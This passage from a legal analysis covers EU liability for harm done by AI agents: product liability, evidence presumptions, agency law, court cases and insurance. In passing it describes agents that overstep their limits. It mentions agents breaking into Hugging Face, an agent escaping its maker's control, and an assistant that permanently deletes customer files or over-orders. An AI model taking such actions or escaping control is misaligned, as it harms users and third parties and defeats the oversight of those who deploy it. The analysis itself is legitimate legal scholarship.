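The American practices call for broader reporting than the EU duties do. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires a company to tell the public or the organisation whose systems its agent entered, though data protection law may do so if personal data leaked. A prompt message from the company would help the people who run a registry such as RubyGems more than a confidential report sent to Brussels, because they could look for damage while the traces were fresh. The EU duties are stronger, however, because an American company can ignore all ten practices without a penalty but risks a fine if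 it fails to report a serious incident under Article 55.

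## Liability when an agent causes harm

The AI Act does not give people harmed by an AI agent a claim for compensation, and any fines go to public budgets. Victims have to rely on other laws, mainly product liability, contract, data protection and national negligence rules. These laws differ in who can claim, for which losses, and what the victim must prove.

### Software as a product

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, meaning they must pay even if they were not careless. The 1985 directive it replaces did not mention software, which left unclear whether a program was a product. The new definition includes software, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud, and recital 13 treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The Directive applies regardless of an agent's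 risk class under the AI Act, so it covers the office assistant as well as the recruitment agent.

Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Covered by the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Death, injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself or to property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless someone uses the data for professional purposes, even in part |
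| Lost money without any of the above ("pure economic loss") | No |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself |

An applicant whom the recruitment agent rejects because of a career gap therefore cannot claim compensation under the Directive for the lost job, but can sue the employer under equality law. If the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must disprove it.

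A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the other products it is likely to work with, and its ability to learn after the sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the resulting harm. An agent's manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just because nobody could have predicted the agent's steps. It also cannot avoid liability by warning users that AI makes mistakes, because warnings cannot make a defective product safe.

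The test is still hard to apply to agents, because people have few settled expectations of them. An assistant that wipes a disk when asked to tidy a folder is surely defective, but one that loses a single file in 100,000 may not be. A court could compare the assistant with a careful human assistant or with competing products. The Directive does not specify which comparison to use, only that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

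### Evidence and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, the manufacturer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, and the court can order it to present that evidence in an understandable form. The court must presume a defect in three situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. This includes lacking a logging function that the law requires.
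- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If the damage is typical of the defect, the court also presumes the causal link. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

These rules are weaker for agents outside the high-risk class. A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, and the AI Act does not require the office assistant to keep logs, so a provider that kept none would not be withholding anything. The claimant would then have to argue that proof is excessively difficult, and the missing log should make that argument easier. The Directive also leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, although the useful record may belong to the employer or a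 storage service.

### Updates and later defects

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A company that can still send updates to an agent remains in control of it. If a new model version makes the office assistant delete files, the provider is liable even if the version it first sold was safe.

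Another defence applies if even the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence looks weak for deleted files, since researchers have already collected hundreds of reports of agents damaging files. Member states may also exclude the defence. An overview by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that have kept it or plan to, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft law leaves it out.

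Victims have three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. A builder that repeatedly makes substantial modifications to its agent may therefore remain liable for much longer.

### National laws in December 2026

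Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the Product Liability Directive into national law. Following a correction to the original text, it applies to products placed on the market from that day (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026).

| Stage in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | 3: Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | 12, including Germany, Italy and Poland |
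| First steps only | 7, including Austria, France and Ireland |
| No known public progress | 5: Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. No full count more recent than August seems to exist, but several countries will almost certainly be late.

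Delay in implementing the Directive harms victims because a directive binds states, not companies. Until Austria passes its implementing law, an Austrian whose files an agent has deleted cannot rely on the Directive against the agent's provider. Austrian courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

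### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive for cases that depend on fault, meaning that the defendant was careless or broke a legal duty. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one. The victim would still have had to prove the fault, and that the output caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk class, the presumption would have applied only where the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

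The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. The withdrawal matters most to companies and to people who suffer losses such as discrimination, because the proposal would have covered them and product liability does not. Under ordinary national rules, they must usually prove what the defendant should have done differently and that this would have prevented the harm. When an agent causes the harm, they may have to show that better testing of a model would have changed one step out of hundreds.

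In an October debate reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, but the new Directive already covers software that causes that kind of damage, which weakens the comparison. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, but the Act does not compensate people who are harmed. The division is not strictly along party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that the centre-right MEP Axel Voss also sees gaps in the law.

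Van Sparrentak's stronger point is that a liability act should cover testing and development. Even if the Directive had already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not have used it, because companies cannot claim under it. If a person were harmed in such an incident, the maker could argue in its defence that it had never put the model on the market or into service.

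Gianmarco Gori raised a related defence with Soares, that a product left the manufacturer's control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether a company need only say it did not want this, or whether someone should examine what the company did to prevent it. The defence looks weak for an agent that escapes by itself, because an agent is not a person and recital 49 describes another person removing the product.

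### A wrong order and deleted films

Suppose a limited company with five staff converts old family films to digital files. The owner tells the company's AI assistant to reorder 50 memory sticks at €15 each and free up some space on the company's drive. The assistant orders 500 sticks, for €7,500 instead of €750. It also permanently deletes the films of two customers, a retired teacher and a museum, neither of whom has another copy.

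If a company's AI assistant adds an extra zero to an order, the company is probably bound by the order under German law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2012, in a case about an automated flight booking, that a declaration comes from the person using the computer system, not from the system. The company may be able to cancel the contract because of the mistake. In 2005 the same court let a seller cancel after faulty software had advertised a €2,650 laptop for €245, and an extra zero is a similar error. If the assistant instead misjudged how many items the company needed, a German court might treat the order as a bad business decision and not let the company cancel. A company that cancels must normally compensate a supplier that relied on the order.

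The company cannot recover the extra €6,750 under the Directive because it is not a natural person and the loss is purely economic. A self-employed owner could not recover a purely economic loss either. The remaining option is a contract claim against the assistant's provider, whose terms may exclude or limit it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses caused by an AI agent with the client.

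The teacher and the museum have different claims for the same deletion.

| Possible defendant | The teacher | The museum |
|---|---|---|
| The film company | Contract or negligence; data protection law if its security was inadequate | Contract or negligence |
| Agent builder | The Directive, if the assistant was defective | Negligence |
| Model maker | The Directive, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective | Negligence |
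| Supplier of the storage tool | The Directive, if the tool was defective | Negligence |

The teacher's strongest claim under the Directive is against the agent builder. The model maker can avoid liability by proving that the assistant's design caused the defect, for example because the builder let it delete files permanently without confirmation. The storage tool worked properly if it deleted exactly the files specified in the assistant's command. If more than one of these companies is liable, the teacher can claim the full amount from any of those liable and leave them to divide the cost. The builder cannot reduce the claim by pointing out that the film company should have kept a backup, or exclude it through the builder's terms of service.

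The builder's best argument is that the film company was using the files professionally, which would exclude them from the Directive's protection. The Directive does not specify whose use counts. The teacher can reply that the films were private and that the rule is meant to protect private people, which seems the better reading. Even if the teacher wins, the compensation may be small. The Directive covers the cost of restoring data, but family films that nobody can restore have almost no market value, and any compensation for the emotional loss depends on national law.

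The museum has a good contract claim against the film company, but the company has only five people and may be unable to pay. The museum would probably have to prove negligence to recover from the builder, without the presumption that the withdrawn directive would have provided.

### Human agents and software agents

Agency law has long governed people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt analyses AI agents using this law and the economic theory of how to control people who act on one's behalf.

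**Authority** determines what an agent may do for its principal, the person it represents. A human agent who receives a vague instruction, such as "Free some space", must interpret it reasonably and ask when in doubt. An agent's unauthorised act can still bind the principal if the principal gave outsiders good reason to believe the agent had authority. This rule protects the supplier of the memory sticks.

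**Loyalty** requires an agent to put the principal's interests before its own. An AI assistant earns no money itself, but its provider could design it to prefer shops that pay the provider a commission.

An agent normally needs the principal's consent to delegate, because the principal chose that particular agent. An AI agent may start several other agents during one task without the user knowing.

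These rules are useful for designing an agent, but agency law depends on sanctions that do not work on software. A human buyer who exceeds their authority can lose their job or have to pay the supplier. Software has no job or money to lose, and nobody can sue it because it has no legal personality. Kolt argues that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that make opaque decisions at great speed and scale. The law therefore has to decide which person or company bears the loss.

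### What courts have decided

Courts have so far been reluctant to excuse companies that blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812 including interest and fees.

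In the same year, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service responsible for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service argued that its software worked automatically, but the court attributed the publication to the service because it had chosen to use that software.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, is closer to the mistaken order. Trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the majority held that the platform broke its contract by cancelling the trades. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That test works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it is much less helpful for an agent that works out a price or quantity its builder never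 considered.

An agent's builder can also face a claim directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California in 2024 let a job applicant proceed with a claim against a supplier of screening software on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software had discriminated. The case matters for the recruitment agent because the "agent" in the legal sense was the software company, which can be sued and has money to pay damages.

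### Strict liability, fault and insurance

Strict liability gives a builder a reason to prevent harm even if no victim could prove carelessness. Suppose an assistant carries out ten million tasks a year and wrongly deletes private files in one of every 100,000, at an average loss of €500. The yearly damage is

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 × €500 = €50,000

A confirmation step that costs €30,000 a year and prevents 80% of these losses saves €40,000. A builder that has to pay for all the damage will add the step. Under a fault rule, the builder may leave the step out if it expects few victims to sue or to prove that the omission was careless.

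The argument for fault-based liability is that a careful company should not have to pay for every accident, especially when customers decide what an agent can access. Strict liability could also discourage small builders from offering useful products. The Directive partly addresses this concern because a victim must still show a defect, and an agent can cause harm without being defective.

Strict liability is the better rule for injuries and lost private data. The victim usually had no say in how the agent worked, while the builder can improve it and spread the cost over all its customers. Applying strict liability to every bad purchase an agent makes would go too far, because the builder cannot know what each customer's orders are worth and businesses can agree on spending limits. A fault rule with easier proof, as in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, would suit those losses better.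 Small businesses need such a rule most because they can seldom negotiate the terms.

Insurance can help when the liable company cannot pay, but the Directive does not require manufacturers to buy it. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their product liability, cyber and technology policies cover lost data and what they exclude. Agents are also difficult to insure because many can fail together. A single faulty model update could make thousands of assistants delete files on the same day, whereas most insured delivery vans will not crash at once. Insurers can limit this risk by capping their total payout, but the money might then run out before all victims of a large failure are compensated.
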